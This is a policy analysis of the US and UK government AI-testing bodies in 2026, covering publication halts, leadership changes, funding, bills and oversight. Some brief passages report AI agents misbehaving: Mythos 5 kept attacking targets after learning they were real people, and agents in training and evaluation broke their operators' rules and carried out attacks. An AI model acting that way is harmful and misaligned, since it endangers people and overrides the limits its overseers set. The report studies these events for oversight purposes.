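On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). He gave the main work on frontier models to three agencies: the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). They had 60 days to do two things:

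- Develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
- Design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners.

The three agencies must consult the Commerce Secretary through the director of NIST, but Trump didn't mention the centre. He also ruled out using this part of the order to create a mandatory licence for new models.

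There is a good case for involving the NSA, which knows far more about foreign states' hacking than a few dozen people at NIST can. The Treasury is a less obvious choice, but its Secretary, Scott Bessent, had worried about what Anthropic's Mythos model could do to the financial sector, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). Some officials, however, thought the order gave a new group work the centre was already doing.

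A week later, on 9 June, the Wall Street Journal reported that the administration had told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the order. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was among the officials who gave the instruction, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays the Journal's story. The Journal expected the centre to keep testing models internally and working with other agencies.

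Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected in a 26 June letter to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser (Budd, 2026). He asked them to let the centre publish "to the extent possible". He supported a role for the NSA but argued that open findings help other researchers and that the centre's reports had warned American businesses about security flaws in DeepSeek's models.

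Fall resigned on 20 July, about three months after taking the job, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. The Commerce Department gave CyberScoop no further details about why he left. In a letter to the Commerce Secretary, Khanna (2026) cites reporting that the White House "ousted" Fall, but also says he resigned. Without better evidence, it is safer to call his departure a resignation. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST and a former engineering dean at Purdue University, became acting head and still held both posts in November.

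On 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the force, which reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. The other three leaders come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Department of War and the federal personnel office, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. None of the four comes from NIST or the Commerce Department.

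Five weeks later, the Associated Press reported, in a story carried by ABC News, that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former officials who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. They described a change in who the staff answer to, but didn't claim that anyone had altered a finding.

### What did the halt cover?

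NIST published assessments by the centre after the halt began, although the Associated Press also wrote that the centre had "stopped publishing its research". One covers GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. According to CAISI, the centre finished that work on 8 July and NIST released the results on 17 July, more than five weeks after the Journal's report. About a week later, NIST published the centre's joint assessment with AISI of Kimi K3, another Chinese model.

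The halt therefore didn't cover every report. Officials probably stopped reports on the models that American developers submit for testing, and either exempted Chinese models or cleared these two reports individually. This is an inference from the reports that were published, because the administration hasn't published the instruction.

The Associated Press's account of the autumn was closer to the truth. In late November, the news section of the centre's NIST page still featured the GLM-5.2 assessment. But the centre continued to publish guidance on methods, releasing its draft on measuring uplift that month. This evidence fits a halt to most reports on named models better than a halt to all research.

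The halt also had a limited effect on what the centre published about American models. Its last full reports on any of them were the joint ones with AISI in 2024. Since then it has mostly published American models' scores as comparisons for Chinese ones, and it continued to do so during the halt. The GLM-5.2 report, for example, gives hacking scores for GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview. The public lost the prospect of full reports on new American models, just after three more developers had agreed to supply their models.

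How long the halt should have lasted is less clear. The three agencies' 60-day deadline was 1 August. If they met it, a halt that depended on their work could have ended that month, but the Associated Press was still describing the halt in November.

Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with China, raised a separate problem, citing a press report that the centre's latest evaluations of Chinese models no longer covered propaganda and censorship. The centre had measured both in DeepSeek's models in 2025, and under Trump's AI Action Plan it was to publish such work "as appropriate". The key findings on GLM-5.2 don't mention either topic. The Kimi K3 assessment is weaker evidence of a change, because the two bodies had limited it to hacking from the start.

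### Secrecy and closeness to the White House

According to the Journal, the instruction came amid concern that models such as Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston described Trump's AI agenda as a "whole-of-government effort" to which many agencies contribute.

The security concern is a good reason to withhold details. A report describing how a model broke into a type of system could help an attacker do the same, and even a high score might help foreign spies choose which model to steal. The concern is a weaker reason to withhold an overall conclusion, and the administration didn't apply it consistently, since NIST published Mythos Preview's hacking scores in July.

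Secrecy almost immediately made it harder for outsiders to judge a government decision. On 12 June, three days after the Journal's report, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both off for everyone. According to the U.S. Senate's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), the department gave no public reason at first, and the concern was later described as a narrow jailbreak. The department lifted the last restrictions after 18 days. A short public summary of the centre's own tests would have helped outsiders judge whether the danger justified cutting off every customer.

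The same episode is the best argument for bringing the centre closer to the White House. Transformer reports that the centre had only a minor role in the decision, which came out of a contest between Bessent, Wiles, the former AI adviser David Sacks and others with access to the president. Fall reportedly received a briefing on the model's capabilities and later held technical meetings with Anthropic and officials, but his staff's tests seem to have had little influence. If the centre's officials reported directly to the White House, someone who had tested the model might be present when the president's advisers decided what to do about it.

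White House support could also strengthen the centre's case for more funding than its current $10 million a year, although Congress would still have to agree.

Critics fear that officials will alter the centre's findings or stop it from publishing them to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped for nonpartisan or bipartisan experts in such bodies. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues more broadly that the administration's openness to outside interests undermines trust in its oversight of AI. There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a result, but officials have already told the centre to pause its reports.

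The informal arrangement adds to the problem because it may leave no record that Congress could ask for. The president already had authority over the centre through the Commerce Secretary and the director of NIST, and a formal order through them would normally leave a record. A White House official could instead suggest in a phone call that a report should wait.

A testing body can be close to political leaders without being compromised. Jade Leung advised the British prime minister on AI while she was AISI's chief technology officer. AISI is now part of the Cabinet Office, and its researchers have continued to publish. The White House could let the centre's staff publish their conclusions, with dangerous details removed, and still get most of the benefit of the centre's advice.

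### How ministers direct AISI

AISI has no statute of its own, and ministers have already changed its scope once. On 14 February 2025, Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute. He said it would study serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, or commit fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The government also announced a team that would work with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, to study criminal misuse of AI.

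This narrowed AISI's work on society, though AISI still has a team that studies AI's influence on people. AISI is now less likely to investigate an AI system that treats benefit claimants unfairly, which can do a lot of harm without threatening national security.

Four months later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick removed the word "safety" from the American body's name, acting under Trump's direction, according to NIST. He said people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". Neither Parliament nor Congress had to vote on these changes.

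AISI has also changed directors at least twice since the summer of 2025. Nobody has reported that a minister forced any of them out, whereas the White House reportedly removed Burns because of a former employer.

The selection process gives AISI some protection. The Director is a civil servant, so the usual rule of open competition applies, and AISI advertised the post in mid-2026. AISI said candidates needed a record of "holding difficult positions with senior stakeholders where evidence demands it". The successful candidate would also advise ministers and be accountable for that advice. However, departments can make exceptions to open competition, as has happened in AISI's own hiring, and ministers themselves chose its chair, Ian Hogarth, in 2023.

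### What AISI holds back

AISI keeps many of its test questions secret and withholds some results for security reasons. Its biology findings from the 2024 joint tests are still unpublished.

AISI also withheld the names of five leading models when it published their test results in May 2024, labelling them by colour instead. Readers could see what the models could do in general, but a company choosing between them could not tell from the results which was safer. AISI has since named many more models.

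Developers see AISI's findings early, which gives them a chance to fix flaws, correct mistakes and object. The detailed terms of AISI's testing arrangements aren't public, so it's unclear whether a developer can stop a report or only ask for changes. In either case, AISI would have a reason to listen, because the developer controls access to its next model.

AISI's publications suggest that developers don't have a general veto. In October 2026, weeks after Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1, AISI reported that Mythos 5 kept attacking targets after learning that they were real people. Anthropic is very unlikely to have asked for that result to be published. In August, AISI had also published an account of its own failed test a week after stopping it, although the incident embarrassed the government. In July, during the American halt, AISI published its comparison of open-weight models with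 the best closed ones.

These examples can't show how many reports AISI has dropped or softened, because a developer or minister who persuaded AISI not to publish something would probably leave no public trace.

### Questions from Parliament and Congress

In Britain, ministers answer to Parliament for AISI. Members can send them written questions, and select committees (small cross-party groups that examine government) can call ministers and officials to give evidence. Narayan and AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, both replied to committee chairs in September 2026, and de Zoete's letter confirmed on the record, within weeks, that AISI didn't have Mythos 5.1.

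But officials who appear before a committee speak on behalf of their ministers. If a minister had blocked a report, AISI's Director couldn't easily tell the committee that he disagreed. Committees can criticise the government, which normally replies to their reports within two months, but they can't order AISI to publish.

Members of Congress have asked more pointed questions about the NIST centre. The Associated Press dates these to August, but Budd had already written in June. On 3 August, five Democratic senators asked the administration which agencies evaluate models and make decisions about them, and what part the centre plays. They also asked whether independent experts could take part in benchmarking, and how companies could challenge a restriction. They wanted an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. On 13 August, Khanna asked Lutnick to justify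 the changes of leadership, the missing notice and the halt by 1 September.

Recipients don't have to answer letters like these. A congressional committee can issue a subpoena, but Khanna's party was in the minority in the House and couldn't issue one alone. By November, the White House still wasn't responding to the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre.

The letters show that the centre has support in both parties. Budd wanted it to keep exposing weaknesses in Chinese models, while the Democratic senators worried that unexplained restrictions on American models would push customers towards Chinese ones. A president who closed the centre would have to argue with some members of his own party.

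### If a minister or president turned hostile

A hostile leader could begin by replacing the person in charge, as the White House did with Burns within days. A British minister would usually have to go through the department's most senior official, who manages its staff, and follow rules on fair recruitment. These rules would slow a minister down but might not stop one. In September 2022, the new Chancellor, Kwasi Kwarteng, removed the Treasury's top official, Tom Scholar, in his first week.

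Stopping a report would be easier. Neither body has a legal right to publish, so an instruction from above is enough. AISI's habit of publishing often may not protect it, even though people would notice if it stopped. The centre published its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro in May, and people noticed when the administration restricted it in June, but six months later there was still no full report on a new American model.

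A leader could also close either body without passing a law. Prime Minister Andy Burnham moved AISI to a different department in July with an announcement, and he could probably abolish it the same way. NIST exists under an act of Congress, but no act sets out the duties of its centre, although some members of Congress want to change that. The American centre has a little more financial protection because Congress provides its $10 million a year, and a president who shut it down would have to account for the money. British ministers have more freedom to move funds within a department's budget.

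A British government usually has a majority in the House of Commons, so Parliament is unlikely to protect AISI from the ministers in charge of it. Congress can act against a president's wishes if it has the votes to override a veto, so the American centre could in principle end up with stronger protection than AISI has.

In practice, AISI was much freer to publish in 2026, mainly because its ministers wanted it to succeed. They raised its funding in October, and Narayan lobbied Washington to restore its access to American models. AISI has not yet had a minister who wanted its researchers to keep quiet.

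## Which features account for the difference, and could NIST acquire them?

AISI can put more people on a test, spend longer attacking a model's safeguards, and say more publicly about American models than the NIST centre can. At least six explanations are possible, and each leads to a different prediction.

| Explanation | What we should see if it were the main cause |
|---|---|
| Money | The centre does the same kinds of test as AISI, but fewer, and grows when its budget grows |
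| Hiring freedom and pay | AISI can't turn its money into staff until its hiring rules change |
| A mandate to test in-house | The centre rarely tests models itself, even when it has staff and access |
| Location in a ministry | Other parts of NIST don't run tests either, and AISI's work changes when it moves department |
| Backing from the head of government | A body's work changes when its political support changes, even on the same budget |
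| Access to models | A body that loses access stops testing closed models and carries on with open-weight ones |

The two countries differ on nearly all of these features, so comparing them can't show which ones account for the difference. Changes within one country are better evidence, because most other conditions stay the same.

### Mandate and location

A difference in mandate is the easiest explanation to rule out, because the centre's written duties include leading evaluations and it had completed more than 40 by May 2026.

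The centre also has duties besides testing. IFP estimates that the main duties the Trump administration gave it cost $52 million a year. Monitoring AI progress and running evaluations account for $13.7 million of that, about a quarter. Developing evaluations and standards takes $24.6 million. Sharing findings, shaping international standards and coordinating with industry take another $10.2 million, and bringing experts into government takes the rest.

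These other duties probably reduced the centre's testing somewhat, but they can't explain most of the gap. Even if all its employees worked only on testing models, the centre would still have fewer testers than AISI has technical staff.

Where a testing body sits in government doesn't explain much either. NIST has tested face recognition software since 2000, so a standards agency can run its own tests and publish unwelcome results. AISI's teams carried on with the same kinds of evaluation after it moved to the Cabinet Office in July 2026, but this is limited evidence, because only a few months have passed and an accident interrupted AISI's work within days of the move.

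### Hiring rules and money

AISI had money before it had most of its staff. Ministers committed £100 million to its predecessor in 2023, but AISI had only about two dozen researchers in early 2024. The Civil Service Commission then let it appoint specialists without open competition. AISI reported over 30 technical staff on an undated, apparently older page, and now says it has over 100.

We would expect this order of events if the hiring rules had been limiting AISI's growth. But a new organisation would have grown anyway, and AISI's funding also increased in 2025, so the exception can't explain all of the growth. Its clearest effect was faster hiring, since AISI could appoint at least 15 highly paid recruits in about six months without separate approvals.

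NIST already has flexible hiring powers and can pay some scientists more than AISI's top technical grade, but its centre can afford only a few dozen people. Britain had money in early 2024 but a slow way to hire, so its team was also small. A testing body seems to need both money and flexible hiring, and the centre's main shortage is money.

The difference in money also fits what each body has done. A small team can download an open-weight model and assess it in a few weeks, and the centre has published more reports of this kind than AISI. Attacking a company's safeguards every week for months takes many more people, and AISI has done much more of that work. The attack that the centre's staff found on ChatGPT Agent suggests that the centre has the skill for such work but too few people.

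### AISI with less access

The September 2026 dispute looks like a natural experiment on the effect of model access, because Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI while AISI's staff, budget and software stayed the same.

The effect of limited access can't be isolated here because AISI was also recovering from the July incident. According to AISI, security work occupied several of its teams, and it could resume most testing only around 1 October. Reports that the White House had dropped its objection came on 11 October. Access may therefore have been the main obstacle for only about ten days, which is too short to measure any effect on AISI's output.

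AISI's publications from that autumn don't settle the matter. AISI reported on GPT-6 Astra, but it had tested that model before its release at the start of September. It also reported on Mythos 5, which it had been using since July.

Access still matters model by model, because the dispute didn't stop AISI from studying models it already had. But access can't explain why AISI has done more than the NIST centre. The centre has agreements with five leading American developers and a government that can put pressure on all of them, so it would be ahead if access were the main cause.

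### The centre with less political support

In June 2026, the White House told the centre to pause its public reports on model reviews. The centre had just signed agreements with three more developers, and its budget didn't change at that point. Testing continued, which suggests that political support isn't the main source of testing capacity.

Two people familiar with the centre told Transformer that it was still testing frontier models and doing research. The centre's report on GLM-5.2, a model that Z.ai released a week after news of the pause, is better evidence that testing continued.

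The centre also kept writing guidance. In October it worked with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) on ten voluntary practices for incidents in which agents break their operators' rules during training or evaluation. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that the document draws on the centre's experience of running secure tests of frontier models. The practices for developers include watching for unexpected activity, shutting down the behaviour, confirming that they have contained it before the agents resume work, and notifying the government. An agent-focused task group in NIST's consortium commented on the text.

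The loss of political support therefore ended the centre's public reports and greatly reduced its influence, but the centre could still run tests, at least at first. The longer-term effect may be worse, because staff have left and researchers have less reason to join a body that can't publish their work.

President Trump's administration was still interested in frontier AI. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes an "unprecedented expansion" of federal oversight that month, including a request that OpenAI limit the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. But most of the new work went to other agencies, and a president's interest in AI testing helps the centre only if he wants the centre to do it.

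The administration also sent mixed signals, and it would be wrong to conclude that it set out to underfund the centre. Its budget request for fiscal year 2027 included $27 million for the centre, nearly three times the current appropriation, according to IFP. Of that, $16 million was for expansion, including rapid tests of frontier systems and evaluations of Chinese models.

AISI has had the support of at least three prime ministers from two parties, so nobody knows how it would fare under one who disliked it.

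### Checks from other countries

Britain and the United States belong to a ten-member network with Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and Singapore. The network finished its first guidance on good evaluation practice at its July 2026 meeting in Seoul, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Three of the other members help check the explanations.

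Japan's institute began in 2024 with a small staff and spent much of its early effort on guides to evaluation and red-teaming. This is consistent with headcount limiting how much an institute can test, since a few people can write a guide that many organisations use. But Japan may have preferred guidance from the start, in which case a larger budget would have produced more guides.

Singapore's institute took part in a joint test with AISI and the NIST centre in 2024, and it also convenes experts. In May 2026, Singapore hosted a scientific meeting that led to a report on AI safety (Casper and Mindermann, 2026, in *Singapore Consensus 2026*). Its steering committee includes professors from Berkeley and Tsinghua, the head of an industry body for frontier developers, and an official from Singapore's media and technology regulator. A small country can bring Chinese and American experts together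 more easily than either superpower can, and doing so doesn't require a large testing staff.

The European Union's AI Office is the best test of whether legal powers explain the difference. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself or appoint experts to do so, and fine providers that refuse. Weak legal powers don't seem to be the main obstacle to access. If they were, Europe should have had the fullest access in 2026, but the EU's cybersecurity agency, which is separate from the AI Office, waited months for Mythos 5 and didn't get Mythos 5.1.

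That example is weak evidence because the Commission has had the power to enforce these rules only since August 2026. The AI Office might get more from developers once it has used the power a few times. All three bodies also differ from AISI in size, purpose and law at once, so comparing them with AISI raises the same problem as comparing Britain with the United States.

### How much testing would the money buy?

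If money is the centre's main problem, Congress could fix it. The proposals range from $20 million to $100 million a year.

IFP's method can be used to estimate roughly how many staff each sum would pay for. It starts with a full cost of about $350,000 per employee and adds 10% for other overheads. It then adds 18% of that total, 10% for outside contracts and 8% for computing. Each employee therefore costs the centre about $454,000.

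| Proposal | Yearly funding | Staff it would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriation for fiscal year 2026 | $10 million | about 22 |
| H.R. 9363 | $20 million | about 44 |
| IFP's "limited" centre | $26 million | about 57 |
| President's request for fiscal year 2027 | $27 million | about 59 |
| IFP's "equipped" centre | $84 million | about 185 |
| Great American AI Act draft | $100 million | about 220 |

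H.R. 9363, a bill from Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would double the centre's appropriation, but the centre would still have less than half as many people as AISI has technical staff. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that the centre could then do roughly what it does now, but slightly more of it and slightly better.

IFP's limited centre would run basic evaluations and test new American and foreign models for the most serious risks, such as help with biological weapons. The equipped version would run a much wider set of tests more often, and work closely with the intelligence agencies on foreign AI projects. Its staff and budget would be about the same size as those of AISI, which has some 200 staff.

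IFP also calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match AISI's share of total government spending. This figure is a poor guide to what the centre needs, because testing a model costs about the same in a large country as in a small one. The estimate based on staff and tasks is more useful, although IFP chose its assumptions and wants the centre to grow.

Obernolte thinks the centre will need closer to $100 million a year. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that he and the Democrat Lori Trahan released in June 2026, would authorise $100 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

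H.R. 9363 authorises only $20 million, less than the president had requested, and there are two accounts of why. FedScoop reports that Obernolte offered an amendment for $100 million in committee, then withdrew it because nobody could yet know exactly what the centre would need. Transformer's sources said that a procedural rule stopped larger amendments before anyone formally introduced them, because the House Appropriations Committee had set a $20 million ceiling. Obernolte may have raised the larger figure to make a point, knowing it couldn't pass.

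One objection to giving the centre $100 million is that it couldn't spend the money well at first. AISI took about two years to grow from two dozen researchers to more than 100 technical staff, even with special hiring rules and a government that wanted it to grow. The centre would have to recruit faster than AISI did, without a permanent director. A budget that rose over three or four years would be easier to justify.

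Some of the money could come without a new law. IFP points to NIST's main research account of about $1.1 billion and says managers can reallocate about 70% of it. Raising the centre's budget from $10 million to $84 million would take almost a tenth of that share away from other NIST laboratories. The Commerce Department also has a fund for one-off expenses, and other agencies could pay the centre to run evaluations for them.

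IFP also supports a bill to create a NIST Foundation, a non-profit through which companies and philanthropists could fund fellowships and partnerships. This would be a bad way to pay for testing because the centre would depend on gifts from an industry it is supposed to examine, even if no donor ever asked for anything. Appropriations don't have that problem. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, but Congress would decide how to spend the money.

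### What would a law protect?

H.R. 9363 is also based on the assumption that the centre's insecure legal status harms it. The House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), a draft from 16 June, would establish the centre in law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, which would be its fourth name. The centre would stay inside NIST, and its director would be legally required to evaluate American and foreign models and arrange voluntary testing agreements.

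Some of the provisions respond directly to the centre's problems in 2026:

- The White House would have to include the director in any interagency process on AI policy that it convenes. The director could also send assessments straight to the National Security Council. In June, by contrast, the centre had only a minor part in the decision to restrict Anthropic's models.
- The Commerce Secretary could hire up to 15 experts outside the normal rules on federal appointments and pay, up to the Vice President's salary. That would be about a third of the staff that $20 million would pay for.
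- The director could publish any evaluation that he or she thought appropriate.

The last provision is weaker than it sounds. The Commerce Secretary would still appoint the director and could remove them without any new limits under the draft. If the law had been in force in 2026, the administration could still have replaced Collin Burns after four days. It could also have asked his successor to stop publishing, and a director who wanted to keep the job would probably have agreed.

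The draft might even give companies a veto over the publication of test results. It bars the centre from publishing any information that a developer provides for the centre's work unless the developer consents. A model's score on a secret government test is arguably the centre's own information, and the director's power to publish supports that reading. But a company could argue that the score reveals something about a model that it provided in confidence. Congress could remove the doubt with one sentence stating that test results belong to the government.

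Legal status would still help, because a president couldn't close the centre by announcement and recruits would know that their employer was likely to exist in two years. MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI* reports that, at an earlier hearing, Obernolte called it "unhealthy" for each administration to start a new agency. However, the protection would expire five years after the draft became law.

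The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that the full House hadn't voted on it or the related bills by 17 September. Obernolte hoped to combine them into a single bill for a House vote in December.

He doesn't have long, because unpassed bills lapse when the new Congress meets in January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November. That may help the centre's funding. The committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said in June that she would have supported $100 million.

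### Should the centre leave NIST?

Some members of Congress think the centre should not be part of NIST. The June draft of H.R. 9363 would let the Commerce Secretary study whether to move it elsewhere in the department or make it a separate agency, but wouldn't require the study. The Great American AI Act would take it out of NIST but keep it in Commerce. According to Transformer, some lawmakers have also discussed moving it to the departments of Energy, War or State.

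They argue that the Commerce Department exists to promote economic growth, which can conflict with finding faults in American products. The Energy Department has national security laboratories and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. The Departments of War and State know more than Commerce about military uses and diplomacy.

Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, has argued that the centre should "focus on what NIST is really good at", by which he meant standards. He said good standards would help AI spread through many industries. On this view, turning the centre into a second AISI would waste NIST's main advantage. But by July he had also told Congress that the centre needed more resources to recruit experts in testing, so he doesn't seem to want it to give up evaluation.

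The stronger case for keeping the centre at NIST is that a move wouldn't fix what went wrong in 2026. The orders to remove Burns and pause the reports came from officials above NIST, who would have the same authority over a centre elsewhere in Commerce. Moving to the War Department would bring the centre closer to weapons experts, but they can already join its tests through the TRAINS Taskforce, and the move would make secrecy the normal practice. The centre's few dozen staff would also spend months on new contracts, computer systems and reporting lines.

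A separate agency with its own budget and a fixed-term director would be more independent if Congress wrote those protections into law. Congress could give a centre inside NIST the same protections, so it makes more sense to start with them than with whether to create a separate agency.

Another bill treats access as the main problem. On 10 November, the Democrat Josh Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act, which would require developers to submit powerful models to the NSA before release. The NSA would have 30 days to examine a model for serious cyber, chemical, biological or radiological threats, and could extend the review by another 30. Developers would generally have to follow its recommendations. If the government missed the deadline, developers could release the model, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

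Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations don't have the capacity or the security clearances to replace government reviews. His bill would cover developers that refuse to volunteer, but the five companies with the most obvious need for testing have already signed agreements with the NIST centre, so compulsion wouldn't change its present workload much. The public would also learn less if the main tests moved to an intelligence agency. Whoever runs the tests would still need enough money and staff to meet a deadline.

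Congress also keeps giving NIST more convening work. In October, Republican Pat Harrigan and Democrat George Whitesides proposed that NIST set up a roundtable of AI companies and infrastructure owners to write voluntary cybersecurity standards. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards* reports that NIST would also work with industry on distillation attacks, in which outsiders extract a model's valuable capabilities. This work suits NIST well, but it would bring new deadlines and no additional capacity to test models.

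### AISI takes up standards

Some Americans want NIST's centre to become more like AISI, but AISI has also started to do more of NIST's traditional work. On 12 October 2026 it published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, which sets out its views on how companies should manage risks while they develop frontier models. AISI says it wants to help establish good practice that could later inform formal standards, not to impose requirements, and it names the NIST centre as one of its partners.

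The paper followed a commitment by Prime Minister Andy Burnham at the United Nations in September to work towards principles and standards for the most capable systems. AISI also gives a technical reason, which is that risks now appear while a company is still developing a model, so a test shortly before release may come too late. The attacks that summer by agents in training and evaluation support this.

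AISI is also helping others build their own testing capacity. Its Engineering Playbook describes the software behind its evaluations in five layers, with links to free code where it exists. AISI says other organisations can use the playbook as a model for "building their own AISI". In October, Britain and Canada agreed to develop compatible security standards and explore staff exchanges, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership*.

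Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to go further and support an industry of private evaluators. They worry that its present model depends too much on early access, which the September dispute showed it could lose. Under their plan, AISI would develop Inspect into the software that most testing firms use, so that new firms wouldn't have to build their own. It would also help set the government's requirements for the tests it buys for sensitive uses such as power or water systems. The UK Accreditation Service, the national body that checks testing laboratories, could then certify the firms that met those requirements.

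Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the existing market for these services at 12,500 jobs and more than £1 billion a year, and cite a government estimate that it could reach nearly £20 billion a year by 2030 with the right policies. That would be a twentyfold increase in about five years, so the estimate is better read as an ambition than a forecast. The plan could still make sense if the market were much smaller.

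A good argument for private testing is that firms could test far more systems than AISI can, and those that test systems already on sale don't need the US government's help. The Great American AI Act would have the NIST centre license and oversee the organisations that audit frontier models, and would require the largest developers to hire one of them.

The main danger is that companies can drop an evaluator who writes a harsh report, and certification doesn't change that. In September, the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington civil liberties group, warned in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* that a badly designed system could miss the most important risks or protect AI companies more than people. AISI could reduce this danger by repeating some of the evaluators' tests and publishing any disagreements.

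Private evaluators may also get deeper access than governments have. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that developers let independent evaluators work inside the company, with access to staff, documents and internal systems much like an employee's. Outside tests of a finished model can't show how a company supervises the agents it uses in its own research. The paper also recommends that these assessments be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every three months. Without such reports, the public would have to take the word of evaluators who work in the developer's offices on terms it has agreed to.

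Cavanaugh and Camilleri admit their plan goes beyond AISI's present remit and would need a political decision. They also warn against overstretching its technical staff. Writing requirements, maintaining software for a whole industry and checking private firms' work would take experienced evaluators away from testing new models. If those jobs took 20 of AISI's roughly 100 technical staff, AISI would lose a fifth of the people who distinguish it from the NIST centre. It could hire replacements, since salaries are a fairly small part of its budget, but recruits would need time to learn the work.
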